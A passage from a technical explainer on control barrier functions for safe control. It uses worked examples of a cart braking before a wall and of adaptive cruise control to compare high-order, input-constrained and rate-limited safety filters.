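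Ong and colleagues prove that, under the assumptions of Nagumo's theorem, the inequality with some ω ≥ 0 is indeed equivalent to the theorem's condition on the boundary. Their proof uses the ω from the objection, which is the actual speed of approach divided by α(h). They count the equivalence as an advantage because it makes the condition necessary as well as sufficient for forward invariance, even when the safe set is not compact. For example, the system above the parabola, with ḣ = x₁h + 1, satisfies no ordinary barrier condition, but it satisfies the new one with α(h) = h and ω equal to −x₁ where x₁ is negative and 0 elsewhere.

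Checking that a margin is valid also becomes easier. If actions are unbounded, a designer does not need to search for α and only has to confirm that the margin rises by itself at the boundary states where the action has no influence on ḣ. Any locally Lipschitz policy that satisfies the inequality then keeps the system in the safe set. Ong and colleagues name the assumption of unbounded actions as their main limitation. For example, the cart on the 3 m/s belt passes the check because its action influences ḣ everywhere, but it still hits the wall because its top speed is 2 m/s.

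The Lipschitz requirement limits the approach slightly, because the speed cannot jump to zero at the wall, but it does not set a particular decay rate. A cart meets the requirement if it drives at 2 m/s until it is 2 mm from the wall and then at 1,000d m/s, where d is its distance from the wall in metres.

What restrains the approach further out is the cost on ω. For a cart that wants to travel at 2 m/s, with α(d) = 0.2d, the formula that Ong and colleagues derive becomes

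u = 2 − (2 − α)/(1 + α²/p).

The table gives the resulting speeds, with ω in brackets.

| Distance to the wall | ω fixed at 1 | p = 1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 1.00 m/s | 1.50 m/s (1.5) | 1.99 m/s (2.0) |
| 1 m | 0.20 m/s | 0.27 m/s (1.3) | 1.64 m/s (8.2) |
| 0.5 m | 0.10 m/s | 0.12 m/s (1.2) | 1.05 m/s (10.5) |
| 0.1 m | 0.020 m/s | 0.021 m/s (1.0) | 0.096 m/s (4.8) |

Close to the wall, α is so small that raising ω allows almost no extra speed, and the filter slows the cart instead. With p = 1, ω never exceeds 1.62, so the cart satisfies an ordinary linear condition with a gain of 0.32 per second. With p = 0.01, the largest ω is 10.5 and the gain is 2.1 per second. More generally, on a compact safe set the formula makes ω a continuous function of the state, so ω has a maximum, and the system satisfies the ordinary condition with α multiplied by that maximum. The cost function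 therefore answers the objection, but less firmly as p gets smaller. As p approaches zero, the filter lets the cart move at 2 m/s ever closer to the wall. A designer who wants a known limit on the approach has to calculate the largest ω beforehand or cap it.

The extra variable is most useful where the action has little influence on the margin. The ordinary filter divides its correction by |∇h · g|², so the correction can become very large as that influence shrinks. The optimal-decay filter adds α²/p to the divisor, which is positive everywhere inside the safe set. Ong and colleagues simulated an object that accelerates along a line. The optimal-decay filter's command stayed bounded at the centre of the permitted range, where the ordinary filter's command grew without bound.

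### What "graceful" safety control means

Moon and colleagues define *grace* as a second layer of protection, not the gentle approach to a limit that their paper's title suggests. If the system breaches its primary safe set, it must still stay within a failsafe boundary further out. Their example is US Airways Flight 1549, whose pilot could not keep a safe altitude after the engines failed and landed on the Hudson River instead.

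They rescale the margin so that it is 0 at the safety line and −1 at the catastrophe. For the object with its line at 3 m and the wall at 1 m, the rescaled margin is z = (x − 3)/2. The controller then has to satisfy

ż ≥ −γz/(1 + z).

Near the line, this is almost the same as the linear condition. As z approaches −1, the speed at which the object must return to the line grows without limit. Moon and colleagues prove that an object starting between the line and the wall never reaches the wall and converges back to the line.

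With γ = 3 per second, the graceful condition requires an object at 2 m to retreat at 6 m/s and one at 1.1 m to retreat at 114 m/s. The linear condition requires only 3 m/s and 5.7 m/s. If something pushes the object towards the wall at an extra 10 m/s, the push and the retreat balance 1.25 m past the line under the graceful condition, which is still in front of the wall. Under the linear condition they would balance 3.3 m past the line, which is behind the wall.

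As a by-product, the graceful condition makes the approach from the safe side gentler. It limits the speed to 6(x − 3)/(x − 1), which never exceeds 6 m/s however far away the object is. With the same baseline controller as before, the final slowdown begins at 4 m instead of 3.6 m, and its hardest braking is 2.7 m/s² instead of 5.4 m/s².

The recovery is abrupt. Moon and colleagues also simulate an object that starts at 2 m or 5 m, moving towards the wall at 25 m/s, with a controller that can set any acceleration. A conventional barrier condition fails to prevent the collision from either position. The graceful controller prevents it in every run, with peak accelerations between 200 and 5,500 m/s². Steady braking that just stopped the object at the wall would take 78 m/s² from 5 m and 313 m/s² from 2 m, so much of the peak is due to the controller rather than the starting position and speed.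 The proof would not apply to a machine with ordinary brakes, because its deceleration is limited.

### Safety or manner of approach

α can be read as describing only how the system may approach unsafe states. With an exact model and unlimited actions, the safe set is the same for every α, and the equivalence that Ong and colleagues prove shows that forward invariance places few requirements on α. Parwana and Panagou use α this way for groups of robots. Each robot relaxes its condition for a neighbour whose motion makes the condition easy to satisfy and tightens it for one heading straight towards it, without changing the distance that counts as a collision.

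On the other reading, α is part of the safety claim. A fixed gain puts a lower bound on the margin, which gives an operator or a backup system time to act, whereas Nagumo's condition guarantees only that the cart does not go through the wall. The gain also determines how far a disturbance can push a system past its boundary and whether the filter has any permitted action to choose.

The second reading fits real machines better, but only within limits. For the cart between two walls, with ten updates a second, a gain below 0.5 per second eventually leaves no permitted speed, and a gain above 10 per second can let the cart go through a wall between updates. Within that range, the choice depends on passengers, cargo and time. A controller that changes its own gain must account for these limits.

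## When actions affect the margin only indirectly

The cart has so far chosen its speed directly, which real vehicles cannot do. Let its action u now be its acceleration towards the wall in m/s², with negative values for braking. The state then consists of the distance d and the speed of approach v, and the dynamics are

ḋ = −v, v̇ = u.

The margin h = d changes at the rate ḣ = −v, which does not contain u. The linear barrier condition becomes v ≤ γd, and the choice of u cannot affect whether the present state meets it. A cart 1 m from the wall and moving toward it at 2 m/s is still in the set d ≥ 0, but it needs steady braking of 2 m/s² to stop in time. If its brakes deliver only 0.5 m/s², it hits the wall at 1.7 m/s.

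### Relative degree

The *relative degree* of a margin is the number of times h must be differentiated in time before the action appears. For the cart that sets its speed, the relative degree is one. For the new cart it is two, because ḧ = −u. It would be three if the controller set the rate of change of the acceleration.

In the formal definition in Ames and colleagues' 2016 paper, relative degree two means that ∇h · g is zero and ∇ḣ · g is nonzero everywhere inside the safe set. For the new cart, these products are 0 and −1. They also note that when ∇h · g is zero, either every permitted action satisfies the barrier condition or none does.

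Knowing the relative degree isn't enough to determine whether the controller can keep the system safe. *Higher-Order Mean-Field Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that, for systems described by densities, the relative degree identifies the derivative in which the action can enter, but a suitable permitted action may still not exist.

### The high-order condition

According to *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024), the early remedies included two methods demonstrated for relative degree two and a more general one based on linear control theory. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, gave a simpler construction. It turns the barrier condition itself into a new margin,

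ψ₁ = ḣ + α₁(h),

and imposes a second barrier condition on that margin:

ψ̇₁ ≥ −α₂(ψ₁).

The functions α₁ and α₂ are class-K. Since ψ₁ contains ḣ, its rate of change contains ḧ, which depends on the action. For a higher relative degree, the designer adds intermediate margins in the same way until the action appears. The margin h is a *high-order control barrier function* if the class-K functions can be chosen so that every state where h and all the intermediate margins are zero or positive has a permitted action that satisfies the last inequality.

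With linear functions of gains γ₁ and γ₂, the new margin for the cart is ψ₁ = γ₁d − v. The distance sets a speed limit, γ₁d, and ψ₁ is the cart's spare speed below that limit. The second inequality works out at

u ≤ γ₂(γ₁d − v) − γ₁v.

The first term limits how fast the cart may use up its spare speed. The second accounts for the speed limit, which falls at a rate of γ₁v as the cart gets closer. A cart at the limit has no spare speed and must brake at a rate of at least γ₁v. The table uses γ₁ = 0.2 and γ₂ = 1 per second.

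| Distance | Speed | Speed limit | Spare speed ψ₁ | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0 m/s | 2 m/s | 2 m/s | 2 m/s² |
| 10 m | 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 1 m/s | 0.8 m/s² |
| 10 m | 2 m/s | 2 m/s | 0 m/s | −0.4 m/s² |
| 5 m | 0.5 m/s | 1 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.4 m/s² |
| 5 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s | 0 m/s | −0.2 m/s² |

If the cart starts from rest at 10 m and always uses the highest permitted acceleration, its distance is 12.5e^(−0.2t) − 2.5e^(−t). After the first few seconds, it follows the same path as the cart that sets its speed directly, with a delay of about 1.1 seconds.

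### Which states the condition certifies

The safety proof applies the basic barrier argument twice. The second inequality keeps ψ₁ from becoming negative. As long as ψ₁ is not negative, ḣ ≥ −α₁(h) holds, and this keeps h from becoming negative. The argument needs both margins to be zero or positive at the start, so the certified states are those with

h ≥ 0 and ψ₁ ≥ 0.

*High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) stresses that forward invariance holds only for this intersection. For the cart, the intersection is the set of states with d ≥ 0 and v ≤ 0.2d. When d = 1 m and v = 2 m/s, ψ₁ is −1.8 m/s, so the condition does not certify that state.

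Obeying the inequality from an uncertified start may not prevent a crash. If the cart starts 1 m from the wall, moving toward it at 2 m/s, the condition at first requires braking at 2.2 m/s², more than the steady 2 m/s² that would stop the cart at the wall. But the required braking decreases as the cart slows, and a cart that brakes only as hard as required hits the wall after 0.73 seconds, at 0.86 m/s.

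The condition also excludes some states from which the cart could stop. At 5 m and 2 m/s, ψ₁ is −1 m/s, yet braking at 0.5 m/s² would stop the cart within 4 m. A larger γ₁ admits more states but requires harder braking. With γ₁ = 2 per second, the start at 1 m and 2 m/s is certified, but the cart must begin braking at 4 m/s².

Xiao and Belta point out that a suitable α₁ exists for almost any safe start. The exceptions are on the boundary, where d = 0 and ψ₁ is negative for every α₁ if the cart is still moving forward. Kim, Diagne and Krstić (2025), in *Constant-Sum High-Order Barrier Functions for Safety Between Parallel Boundaries*, calculate the gains from the starting state, which lets them certify every start strictly inside the safe set. For the cart, this means choosing γ₁ greater than the starting value of v/d. Their method assumes unlimited actions, so it doesn't check whether the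 brakes are strong enough for the chosen gain.

They also show how a poorly chosen margin can defeat the construction. An object on a line must stay between −1 and 1, its action is its acceleration, and the margin is h = 1 − x². Then ḣ = −2xv, where v is the object's velocity, and ḧ = −2v² − 2xu. At the midpoint x = 0 the action disappears from ḧ, and the high-order condition with gains c₁ and c₂ becomes

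|v| ≤ √(c₁c₂/2).

With both gains at 1 per second, an object crossing the midpoint at more than 0.71 units per second violates the condition whatever action it takes. The midpoint is still a certified state at any speed, because ψ₁ equals c₁ there. Non-linear functions also give a fixed bound on the speed at x = 0, so they don't solve the problem. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives an example with the same defect, in which the action has no influence where one state variable is zero and no choice of α₁ and α₂ satisfies the condition.

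Kim, Diagne and Krstić propose to fix this by giving each boundary its own margin, 1 + x and 1 − x. The action then influences both margins everywhere. With the same gains for both, the two conditions set a lower and an upper limit on the acceleration. The upper limit is always 2c₁c₂ above the lower one, so some acceleration satisfies both conditions.

### Exponential control barrier functions

An *exponential* control barrier function is the special case in which all the class-K functions are linear. For relative degree two, the condition is

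ḧ ≥ −k₁h − k₂ḣ, with k₁ = γ₁γ₂ and k₂ = γ₁ + γ₂.

A designer can choose k₁ and k₂ with standard linear control methods, but some pairs that bring the margin to zero in the long run are unsafe. In their 2019 survey, Ames and colleagues require the roots of λ² + k₂λ + k₁ = 0, which are −γ₁ and −γ₂, to be real and negative. The starting state must also satisfy the conditions on h and ψ₁.

Complex roots make the margin oscillate and cross zero. Suppose the cart starts from rest at 10 m and accelerates as fast as its condition allows. Under u ≤ 0.02d − 0.3v, the roots are −0.1 and −0.2, and the cart never reaches the wall. Changing the coefficient 0.3 to 0.2 makes the roots complex, and the cart hits the wall after 23.6 seconds at 0.13 m/s.

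The survey applies exponential control barrier functions to a simulated two-legged robot walking across stepping stones, where missing a foothold by a few centimetres would make it fall. The requirement applies to the foot's position at the end of a step, so the designers convert it into two conditions that apply throughout the step. The swinging foot must stay inside one circle and outside another, which guides it to the stone. The margin for each condition is a distance, while the robot's action affects the foot's acceleration, so both margins have relative degree two. Both stayed positive in the simulation.

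### Adaptive cruise control

A designer can avoid the high-order construction by putting speed into the margin from the start. The 2016 paper gives a general recipe, which for the cart leads to the reciprocal barrier

B = 1/d + arctan(−v) + π/2.

The rate of change of B contains u, so B has relative degree one. But B is finite at every positive distance from the wall, even when the cart is 1 mm away and moving at 2 m/s, so the method relies on unlimited braking. Ames and colleagues describe the case of limited actions as an open question.

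For adaptive cruise control, they build the margin from a rule of the road instead. The state consists of the speed v_f of the following car, the speed v_l of the lead car and the distance D between them. The action is the force at the wheels of the following car. A common rule says that the distance in metres should be at least half the speed in kilometres per hour, which is 1.8 times the speed in metres per second. The margin is therefore

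h = D − 1.8v_f.

If a is the following car's acceleration, then ḣ = v_l − v_f − 1.8a. Wheel force determines a, so the relative degree is one. For a car approaching a fixed wall, h ≥ 0 would describe the same states as ψ₁ ≥ 0 with γ₁ = 1/1.8 ≈ 0.56 per second.

In the simulation, the following car starts at 18 m/s, 150 m behind a lead car moving at 10 m/s, and has a target speed of 22 m/s. The first version of the controller puts no limit on wheel force. The following car eventually settles at the lead car's speed and always keeps the required distance, but it accelerates and brakes harder than typical comfort limits allow.

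The second version limits acceleration and braking to 0.25 g, or about 2.45 m/s², which makes the simple margin inadequate. If the following car travels at 22 m/s, the rule allows a gap as small as 39.6 m. With the lead car at a steady 10 m/s, ḣ is −12 + 1.8b, where b is the following car's braking, so keeping the margin from shrinking would take braking of 6.7 m/s². At the 0.25 g comfort limit, the margin shrinks at 7.6 m/s.

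Ames and colleagues therefore include braking ability in the margin. They assume that the lead car brakes as hard as it can until it stops, and that the following car responds at once with its own hardest permitted braking. For each later moment t, they add two lengths: the distance that the gap has lost by then and the distance that the rule requires at the car's reduced speed. The new margin is

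h_F = D − (the largest value of this sum during the braking).

If the smallest margin reached in the worst case is zero or positive, the car can still obey the rule throughout. For a car travelling at 22 m/s behind one at 10 m/s, when both can brake at 0.25 g, the minimum gap is 82 m instead of the 39.6 m that the rule alone requires. A second version has a simpler formula because it keeps the required distance fixed at its value for the original speed, even as the car slows. This version is more cautious and gives a minimum gap of 118 m.

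With these margins, the simulated car stayed within its force limits and kept the required distance at all times. It approached its target speed more slowly and began braking earlier than the car without force limits. The less cautious margin let it follow more closely. The barrier condition on h_F itself produced a smoother force than the reciprocal version did, though Ames and colleagues say their experience of this is limited. They also could not prove that the controller remains Lipschitz once the program includes the force limits.

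Their lane-keeping example applies the same idea to sideways motion. The car may move at most 0.9 m from the centre of the lane and accelerate sideways at no more than 0.3 g. The margin is the distance to the 0.9 m limit on the side the car is moving towards, minus the distance it needs to stop its sideways motion. A car at the centre that drifts sideways at 1 m/s needs 0.17 m to stop, which leaves a margin of 0.73 m. On a simulated curved road, the car stayed within both limits.

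In the 2019 survey, Ames and colleagues generalise the method. The designer picks an emergency manoeuvre, such as full braking or a swerve, and defines the new margin as the lowest value that the original margin would reach during it. For the cart that can brake at 0.5 m/s², the new margin is d − v² when the cart is moving towards the wall. It is 1 m when the cart starts 5 m from the wall at 2 m/s, a start that the linear high-order condition rejected, and −3 m when the cart starts 1 m away at the same speed. The method is harder to apply to more complicated systems, where the designer may have to simulate the manoeuvre from each state and estimate how its outcome changes with the state.

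### Linear and quadratic functions compared

Xiao and Belta also apply their high-order condition to cruise control with distance alone as the margin. A car starts at 20 m/s, with a target speed of 24 m/s, 100 m behind a car that travels at a constant 13.89 m/s. It must stay at least 10 m behind, so its initial margin is 90 m. A factor p multiplies both α₁ and α₂. The version with a square root uses the square root only for α₂ and keeps α₁ linear.

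| Class-K functions | Factor p | Margin after 15 s | Margin after 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and square root | 2 | 1.9 cm | 0.0003 mm |
| Both linear | 1 | 4.1 cm | 0.4 mm |
| Both quadratic | 0.02 | 15.7 m | 13.0 m |

The values of p differ, so the table combines the effects of shape and gain. A calculation that ignores drag can separate the two effects. At its target speed, the car closes in at 10.1 m/s. The linear condition with p = 1 first requires braking at a margin of about 20 m, while the quadratic condition with p = 0.02 requires it at about 45 m. A linear condition with p = 0.45 would also require braking from 45 m, but its margin would fall to about 1.4 m after 15 seconds and 0.2 m after 20. Most of the difference in the table therefore comes from the shape, as it did for the cart that set its speed directly.

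A quadratic function can also delay braking. In another test, with p = 1 for the linear functions and 0.1 for the quadratic ones, the quadratic condition intervened at a smaller margin than the linear one and then required harder braking. By contrast, the square-root version with p = 1 restricted the car from the start, and the car never reached its target speed.

The brakes also limit the choice of p, because they can deliver at most 0.4 g, or 3.9 m/s². In the same calculation, the linear condition requires at most 3.7 m/s² with p = 1 and would require 7.4 m/s² with p = 2. Xiao and Belta report no conflict with the braking limit for p = 1 in the linear case and p = 0.02 in the quadratic case. They rely on a small enough p instead of including the limit in the quadratic program, so their result covers only the simulated start, not every certified state. With linear functions, p must also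 be at least 0.068, because ψ₁ is otherwise negative at the start.

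## Imposing both limits at once

Each limit rules out some behavior that the other permits. For the cart that sets its speed directly, the barrier condition prevents it from drifting smoothly into the wall, and an action-rate limit prevents it from switching erratically between safe speeds.

A designer who wants to exclude both kinds of behaviour can put both inequalities into the safety filter. But for many choices of α, the cart can reach a state where no action satisfies both.

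### When the two limits conflict

A cart travelling exactly at the limit u = α(d) has to slow down as the limit falls. By the chain rule, its speed changes at the rate

u̇ = α′(d)ḋ = −α(d)α′(d).

The rate limit allows braking at no more than r, so the cart can follow the barrier condition only if

α(d)α′(d) ≤ r

wherever the limit can bind, which means at every distance where α(d) is no higher than the cart's top speed. For the linear limit γd, the left-hand side is γ times the cart's speed. It is largest at the top speed of 2 m/s, so with r = 0.5 m/s² the two limits are compatible if 2γ ≤ 0.5, or γ ≤ 0.25 per second.

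The table shows what happens at other gains. The cart drives at 2 m/s until the barrier condition first requires it to slow. It then brakes as hard as the condition requires, up to the rate limit of 0.5 m/s².

| Gain γ | Barrier condition first acts at | Braking it requires there | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 per second | 8 m | 0.5 m/s² | Satisfies both limits |
| 0.4 per second | 5 m | 0.8 m/s² | Exceeds the speed limit until 1.25 m, never reaches the wall |
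| 0.5 per second | 4 m | 1 m/s² | Exceeds the speed limit, stops exactly at the wall |
| 1 per second | 2 m | 2 m/s² | Hits the wall at 1.4 m/s |
| 5 per second | 0.4 m | 10 m/s² | Hits the wall at 1.9 m/s |

With a gain between 0.25 and 0.5 per second, the cart violates the barrier condition for a while but stays safe. Above 0.5 per second it crashes, although every gain in the table would have kept it safe without the rate limit.

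A limit that looks stricter can be harder to combine with a rate limit. The limits 2(d/10)^p all allow 2 m/s at 10 m, where they require braking at 0.4p m/s², which is 0.2 m/s² for the square root, 0.4 for the linear limit, 0.8 for the quadratic and 1.2 for the cubic. The quadratic and cubic limits therefore conflict with r = 0.5 m/s², because they fall fastest where the cart is moving fastest. A cart that starts at 10 m and 2 m/s exceeds the quadratic limit until it is about 6.9 m from the wall, but it still has plenty of room to stop.

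### The braking curve

The product α(d)α′(d) is half the slope of α(d)². If it never exceeds r, then α(d)² grows by at most 2r for each metre, and since α(0) = 0,

α(d) ≤ √(2rd).

The function on the right is the *braking curve*, the highest speed from which the cart can still stop before the wall by braking at r. It is the most permissive choice of α compatible with the rate limit, because αα′ equals r at every distance. With r = 0.5 m/s², the curve is √d, and the cart may drive at 2 m/s until it is 4 m from the wall.

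The rate limit also shrinks the set of states from which the cart can avoid a collision. When the cart could stop at once, every state with d ≥ 0 was safe. Now a cart moving towards the wall at speed u needs

d ≥ u²/(2r),

which is 4 m at full speed and 1 m at half speed. No filter can save a cart that starts closer than this.

Following the braking curve leaves no reserve. If the brakes deliver only 0.45 m/s², a cart that begins to brake at 4 m hits the wall at 0.63 m/s. A designer can add a reserve by calculating the curve for weaker brakes than the cart has. With a curve for 0.4 m/s², for example, the cart starts braking at 5 m.

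The curve is also infinitely steep at the wall, so it does not give a Lipschitz policy there. A function that equals 5d up to 2 cm from the wall and √(d − 0.01) beyond that fixes this, because it is continuous and has a finite slope everywhere. It still satisfies αα′ ≤ 0.5, and the cart starts braking at 4.01 m instead of 4 m.

Another solution is to use the emergency-braking margin, h = d − u²/(2r) for a cart moving towards the wall. Full braking holds this margin constant, so it satisfies the barrier condition for every class-K function, and no gain conflicts with the rate limit. The gain again only determines how early the cart starts to brake. At 2 m/s, the filter starts to slow the cart 6 m from the wall with γ = 1 per second and 4.4 m from the wall with γ = 5.

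### The action as part of the state

The formula for the cart's braking distance is simple because the cart has one action and moves along a line. For other systems, the usual approach is to treat the action u as an additional state and its rate of change, w = u̇, as the new input:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, u̇ = w.

The high-order construction then applies, with the slack in the barrier condition as the new margin:

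H(x, u) = ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)).

For the cart, H = α(d) − u. With a second class-K function α₂, the barrier condition on H becomes

w ≤ α₂(α(d) − u) − α′(d)u.

The rate limit adds the constraint −r ≤ w ≤ r. When H is zero, the condition requires braking at α′(d)α(d), so the two limits are compatible under the same inequality as before.

The gain γ₂ of the second function determines how early the filter acts. Suppose γ = 1 per second and the cart travels at 2 m/s. The original filter starts braking 2 m from the wall, at 2 m/s². With γ₂ = 1 per second, braking begins at 4 m, builds up gradually and peaks at 0.74 m/s². With γ₂ = 0.5, it begins at 6 m and peaks at exactly 0.5 m/s², so a cart that approaches from far away obeys the rate limit even with γ = 1. This does not hold from every state with H ≥ 0, however. A cart that starts 2 m from the wall at 2 m/s has H = 0, and the condition requires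 it to brake at 2 m/s² whatever the value of γ₂.

Ames, Notomista and colleagues (2020), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions for Dynamically Defined Control Laws*, develop this idea for controllers that already specify how the action should change, u̇ = φ(x, u, t). Their motivation was a tracking controller whose actions overshot early in a manoeuvre. They add a correction v to φ and choose the smallest v that satisfies the barrier condition on a margin h(x, u), which may depend on the state, the action or both. Because the condition is linear in v, a quadratic program can find v even when the action enters the dynamics non-linearly.

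The margin h is an *integral control barrier function* if the unmodified controller already satisfies the condition wherever v has no influence on h. The filter then always has a solution. The action is an integral over time, so it is continuous even if the correction has kinks. Ames and colleagues also express a bound on the size of the action as a margin, such as u_max − |u|², and prove that it meets the definition.

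The paper shows how to combine such a bound with a safety condition on the state, but this works only if some v satisfies both, which the designer has to check. The correction v has no upper bound, so for the cart, where v is an acceleration, the filter commands as much braking as the margin requires. The method therefore prevents jumps in speed but does not enforce the limit r = 0.5 m/s².

### Lipschitz actions without a chosen bound

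An ordinary filter can already produce Lipschitz actions. With one barrier condition and no bounds on the action, the filter has an explicit formula that divides by |a|², where a measures the action's influence on the margin. If the proposed action, the slack it leaves and a are all locally Lipschitz functions of the state, and a is never zero where the filter acts, then the filtered policy is locally Lipschitz, which is all the safety proof needs.

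The Lipschitz constant follows from quantities the designer chose for other reasons. For a cart with a constant target speed, the filtered policy is min(2, γd), and its Lipschitz constant is γ. With γ = 20 per second, the policy is Lipschitz, but it brakes at 40 m/s². The constant also bounds only changes in commanded speed caused by changes in the state, not those caused by a human operator suddenly requesting a different speed.

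When a can approach zero, the constant may not be finite. *Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025) illustrates this with a vehicle steering around a circular obstacle at constant speed. The more directly the vehicle heads for the obstacle's centre, the less steering affects the margin. Suppose the vehicle moves at 1 m/s, is 3 m from the centre of an obstacle with a radius of 1 m, and has both gains of its high-order condition set to 1 per second. If its heading is 0.1 radians off the centre, the condition requires it to turn away at 3.2 radians per second. At 0.01 radians off, the required rate is 33 radians per second, and if the heading is on the other side of the centre, the vehicle has to turn in the opposite direction.

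Liu and colleagues also object that solving a program at each time step, as an ordinary filter does to obtain its action, gives no analytical guarantee of Lipschitz continuity. That is right in general, but the explicit formula does guarantee it when there is one condition and no action bounds.

Their solution, the *filtered control barrier function*, puts an auxiliary system between the quadratic program and the machine. The action becomes a state of this system, and several of its time derivatives can too. The program chooses ν, the input to the last derivative in the chain. Liu and colleagues treat the slack in the original condition as a new margin and apply the high-order construction to it. A single quadratic program then handles safety, bounds on the action and Lipschitz continuity. They say that the designer can tune the Lipschitz constant through the method's parameters, and that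 small oscillations may remain.

The guarantee assumes that the program always has a solution, which requires ν to influence the new margin on the boundary of the certified set. But the auxiliary system does not change how steering acts on the obstacle margin, so ν is multiplied by the same factor as the steering action was, and that factor is still zero when the vehicle heads straight for the centre. The definition also allows ν to take any value. If the auxiliary system has only one state per action, ν is the rate of change of the action, so a designer who wants |u̇| ≤ r has to add this bound and check again that it is compatible with the other conditions.

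### Finding a smaller safe set in advance

The methods so far start from a safe set that the designer chose and may find that bounded inputs cannot preserve it. Agrawal and Panagou (2021), in *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*, cut the set down beforehand. They begin with a system that no permitted action can keep in its safe set:

ẋ = x + u, with |u| ≤ 1 and the safe set x ≤ 2.

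At x = 2, even the strongest action, u = −1, leaves x rising at 1 per second. Under that action, x rises from every state above 1, more slowly the closer it is to 1, so the largest set a controller can preserve is x ≤ 1.

Their construction replaces the original margin with

b₁(x) = the smallest value of ḣ(x, u) + α₀(h(x)) over all permitted actions u.

If b₁ is zero or positive, even the worst permitted action satisfies the barrier condition on h. A controller that keeps b₁ from becoming negative therefore keeps h from becoming negative too. In the example, h = 2 − x and the worst action is u = 1. With a linear α₀ of gain 2, the formula gives b₁ = 3 − 3x, so the new set is x ≤ 1, the largest possible. With a gain of 5, the set is x ≤ 1.5, which is still too large, so the designer has to choose a smaller gain or apply the construction again to b₁.

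The last margin in the sequence is an *input-constrained control barrier function* if, in every state where all the margins are zero or positive, some permitted action satisfies its barrier condition. Agrawal and Panagou prove that any Lipschitz policy satisfying this condition keeps the system in that smaller set of states. The high-order construction is a special case because, when the action does not appear in the derivative, assuming the worst action does not change the derivative's value.

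The rate-limited cart fits this method if its acceleration w, between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s², is the action. With gains of 0.5 per second, the first step gives b₁ = 0.5d − u. In the second step, the worst action is to accelerate towards the wall at 0.5 m/s², which gives

b₂ = 0.25d − u − 0.5.

On the edge of the resulting set, full braking prevents b₂ from falling at any speed up to 2 m/s, so the construction is complete and both limits hold from then on. But the set is much smaller than necessary. A cart moving at 2 m/s must be at least 10 m from the wall, compared with 4 m on the braking curve, and a cart at rest must be at least 2 m away. With both gains at 1 per second, the second step would admit a cart at 4.5 m and 2 m/s, but full braking could not keep that cart in the set.

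Agrawal and Panagou give no procedure guaranteed to find suitable gains, and they assume that the final set is not empty. In their cruise-control example, they choose the number of steps arbitrarily. The method's advantage is that most of the work happens before the machine runs. The filter itself needs only the last margin and its derivatives, so it takes about as much computation as an ordinary filter.

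### Combining several margins into one

Bounds on actions and conditions on states can also become parts of a single margin. Rabiee and Hoagg (2023), in *Composition of Control Barrier Functions With Differing Relative Degrees*, pass the action through *control dynamics*, equations that make it a function of the controller's internal state. A bound on the action is then a limit on that state, and the designer can treat it like any other safety margin. The margins have different relative degrees, so Rabiee and Hoagg first apply the high-order construction to those that need it. They then combine the results with a *soft minimum*:

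h = −(1/ρ) log(e^(−ρz₁) + … + e^(−ρz_N)),

where z₁ to z_N are the individual margins and ρ is a positive constant. The soft minimum is a smooth function that lies below the smallest margin by at most (log N)/ρ. With two margins and ρ = 10, the difference is never more than 0.07. If h is zero or positive, all the individual margins are positive.

A single condition replaces the separate ones, so they can no longer contradict one another. Rabiee and Hoagg prove that their quadratic program has a solution throughout the new safe set if the input influences h everywhere on the set's boundary. The program includes a slack variable, much like the one in optimal-decay control barrier functions, so the condition can be relaxed everywhere except on the boundary.

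The conflict between braking and safety reappears in the assumption about the boundary. Suppose the rate-limited cart's action is its acceleration w, and the controller chooses how fast w changes. Braking harder increases the slack in the high-order condition but reduces r + w, the braking still in reserve. Where the cart needs nearly all its braking, these two effects can cancel in the soft minimum, and the input then has no influence on h.

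Rabiee and Hoagg (2024), in *A Closed-Form Control for Safety Under Input Constraints*, weaken the assumption by allowing the input to lose its influence at a boundary state if h is already rising there without it. They also replace the quadratic program with an explicit formula. They write that earlier methods with control dynamics used several conditions at once without guaranteeing that one input could satisfy them all. Their method can guarantee this, but the designer still has to verify the assumption for each system.

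### Testing feasibility over a whole region

For linear systems, a designer can determine exactly whether the conditions are compatible. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) considers safety limits that are linear in the state and barrier conditions with linear class-K functions. Each condition sets a lower or an upper bound on a combination of the actions. Conditions that bound the same combination reduce to one interval. With the actuator limits included, a permitted action exists if the highest lower bound is no greater than the lowest upper bound. If the combinations are independent and the actuator limits apply to each separately, the designer can check them one at a time.

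Because all the bounds are linear in the state, checking the corners of a bounded region is enough. At one corner for the rate-limited cart, it moves at 2 m/s and H = γd − u is zero. The upper bound on w there is −2γ, and the actuator's lower bound is −0.5, so γ can be at most 0.25 per second. The second and final gain, γ₂, multiplies H, so it has no effect at this corner. Mousavi and colleagues distinguish conflicts like this one, which no final gain can remove, from those that disappear once the final gain is large enough.

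In an example from Mousavi and colleagues, an object moves on a line with its acceleration limited to between −2 and 2, and five safety limits apply to its position and velocity. Under the original gains, the certified set includes the state with position 2 and velocity −2.8, where one condition requires an acceleration of 2.6. Halving the first gain in the two conditions that concern position alone removes that state from the set. A common final gain of at least 7/19, or about 0.37, then guarantees that a permitted action exists at every state in the set. They use 0.4 in simulations from eight starting states.

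For systems of this kind, the filter also has an explicit formula when the actuator limits and the measure of departure from the proposed action fit the same combinations. The formula uses only linear functions, maxima and minima, so the filtered policy is Lipschitz over the whole set if the proposed one is. The system stays in the set and the filter always has a solution. The Lipschitz constant still depends on the gains and the system, so to impose a chosen limit on u̇, the designer has to make u̇ the action and include r among the actuator bounds.

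Mousavi and colleagues also simulated an aircraft with two controls and six limits, an upper and a lower limit on each of roll rate, sideslip and sideways load. The six conditions reduce to two intervals, and the filter kept all three quantities within their limits. A comparison filter that covered only roll rate and sideslip let the sideways load reach 0.00975 g, above the limit of 0.008 g. Mousavi and colleagues present the result as empirical because the simulated aircraft was non-linear, whereas their proof covers a linear model of it.

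### Testing feasibility at each update

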